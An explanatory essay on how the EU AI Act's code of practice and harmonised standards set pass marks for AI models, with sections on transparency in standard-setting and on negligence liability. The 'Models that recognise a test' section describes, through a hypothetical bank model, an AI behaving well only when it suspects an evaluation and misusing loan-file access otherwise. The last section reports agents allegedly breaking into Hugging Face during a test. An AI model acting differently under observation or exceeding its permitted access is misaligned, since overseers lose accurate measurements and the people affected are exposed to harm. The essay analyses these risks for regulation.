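The European Parliament's researchers found that, as of October 2026, the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models. A code of practice is used in their place. Independent experts drafted it with contributions from companies, academics and civil society, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Most of the leading Western developers signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

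That chapter applies to models with systemic risk. A company that signs it has to define levels of risk and state in advance which ones it will accept. It also has to evaluate the model, in many cases with outside evaluators, protect the model's parameters against theft, and report serious incidents. The code sets out these steps but lets each company choose the pass marks, meaning the risk levels and the criteria for acceptance. The AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models, can then ask whether those choices make sense.

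Article 55 lets providers rely on the code to demonstrate that they meet their obligations until a harmonised standard exists. The Commission presents the code as a practical tool comparable to standards, but the European Parliament stresses that only harmonised standards give a presumption of conformity. The Act ties that presumption to citation in the Official Journal, a procedure the code never went through. A company that follows a cited standard can expect an authority to explain any finding that its model falls short, whereas a signatory of the code has to show what it did, and the AI Office decides whether that was enough.

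This disadvantages the companies but may benefit everyone else. A presumption makes sense when passing a test is good evidence of safety, but passing a jailbreak test may be good evidence only until someone publishes a new technique.

### Models that recognise a test

Any pass mark depends on the system behaving in use as it did in the test. In 2015 American regulators announced that Volkswagen had programmed its diesel cars to recognise the laboratory emissions test and fully switch on the pollution controls only during it. Language models can come to recognise tests without anyone programming them to, because test scenarios often look artificial and are widely described online.

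The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. Suppose a bank uses a model like this, which would misuse its access to loan files in 10 per cent of real situations but behaves well whenever it suspects a test. In 1,000 test scenarios, it would suspect nothing in 40 and misbehave in about 4 of those. The tester would therefore report a failure rate of about 0.4 per cent, compared with the 10 per cent the bank would experience in real use.

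The example assumes the worst, since a model can suspect that it is being tested and still behave as it otherwise would. The 96 per cent figure does not measure how often suspicion changes behaviour. It does make this hard to find out, because comparing the model's behaviour with and without suspicion leaves only 4 per cent of the cases on one side. Those cases are unlikely to be typical, since something about them made the model less suspicious. The model's written reasoning is also an incomplete guide, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

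The small credit network does not have this problem, because it cannot represent the idea of a test. The provider of the bank's assistant can reduce the problem by hiding the test instructions in copies of real letters and files, and by comparing the test results with logs from ordinary use. Both methods are hard to write into a standard, because the next generation of models may have been trained on any scenario that a committee publishes.

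### Who sets the marks

Choosing a pass mark is partly a political decision. If a stricter limit on defaults makes the bank wrongly refuse more self-employed applicants, engineers can calculate the increase, but they have no special authority to decide whether it is acceptable. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominated the drafting of the AI standards. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, the minutes and the working documents, and to make consultants disclose their clients.

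The Commission had earlier told the group, when asked for the affiliations, that it did not have them. It told the Ombudsman that standardisation is a private activity based on consensus, and that it may not interfere with technical content as long as a standard follows proper procedure and matches the law. It pointed to other controls, saying that seven of its officials were registered as observers on the committee, that about a dozen officials had reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, and that the Parliament or a member state can object to a standard even after the Commission has cited it.

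The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the case on 25 November 2026. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission's review of the standards is meaningful. She also suggested ways for the Commission to get the standards bodies to work more openly. Her office made these suggestions public two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026).

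Her decision clears the Commission of breaking the rules, but the complaint was also about whether the rules are good enough. A refused applicant who wants to know how the bank should have protected its model can read the principles and definitions of prEN 18282 in a free sample, but has to buy the draft to read the measures and tests. In 2024 the Court of Justice held that there was an overriding public interest in access to several harmonised standards on toys, because such standards form part of EU law. It would be hard to justify less access to the standards that determine how banks may score people.

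Other critics think the Act asks too much of developers. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo made this criticism of the Commission's 2021 draft, which required, for example, that data sets be "free of errors and complete", a standard no bank's data meets. Legislators have since qualified that clause with "to the best extent possible", and Articles 8 and 9 tie the other duties to the state of the art and to what is technically feasible. The final Act therefore demands less of developers than the draft did, but it is also less predictable for them, because nobody can look up what is feasible as they could look up a fixed threshold.

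### A court that cannot wait for a standard

A court hearing a case has to decide whether safeguards were good enough even if no standard exists. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI because the company's AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation in July. The state argues that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026).

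If the court applies ordinary negligence principles, it will ask what a reasonably careful company would have done. Common industry practice is evidence of reasonable care but does not settle the question. In 1932 an American appeals court held the owner of two tugboats liable for losing barges in a storm, because the tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but the judges reasoned that a whole industry may be slow to adopt a cheap and obviously useful precaution.

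A court could apply the same reasoning to an AI developer that did not take a precaution such as cutting off a test environment from the internet, whatever its competitors do. Following a recognised standard would help the developer's defence, but American courts generally treat compliance as evidence of reasonable care, not proof of it. A European provider with a presumption of conformity would be in a stronger position before a market surveillance authority. However, providers will not have that presumption for the robustness of their models until the remaining standards appear in the Official Journal, and until then they will have to defend their own pass marks.
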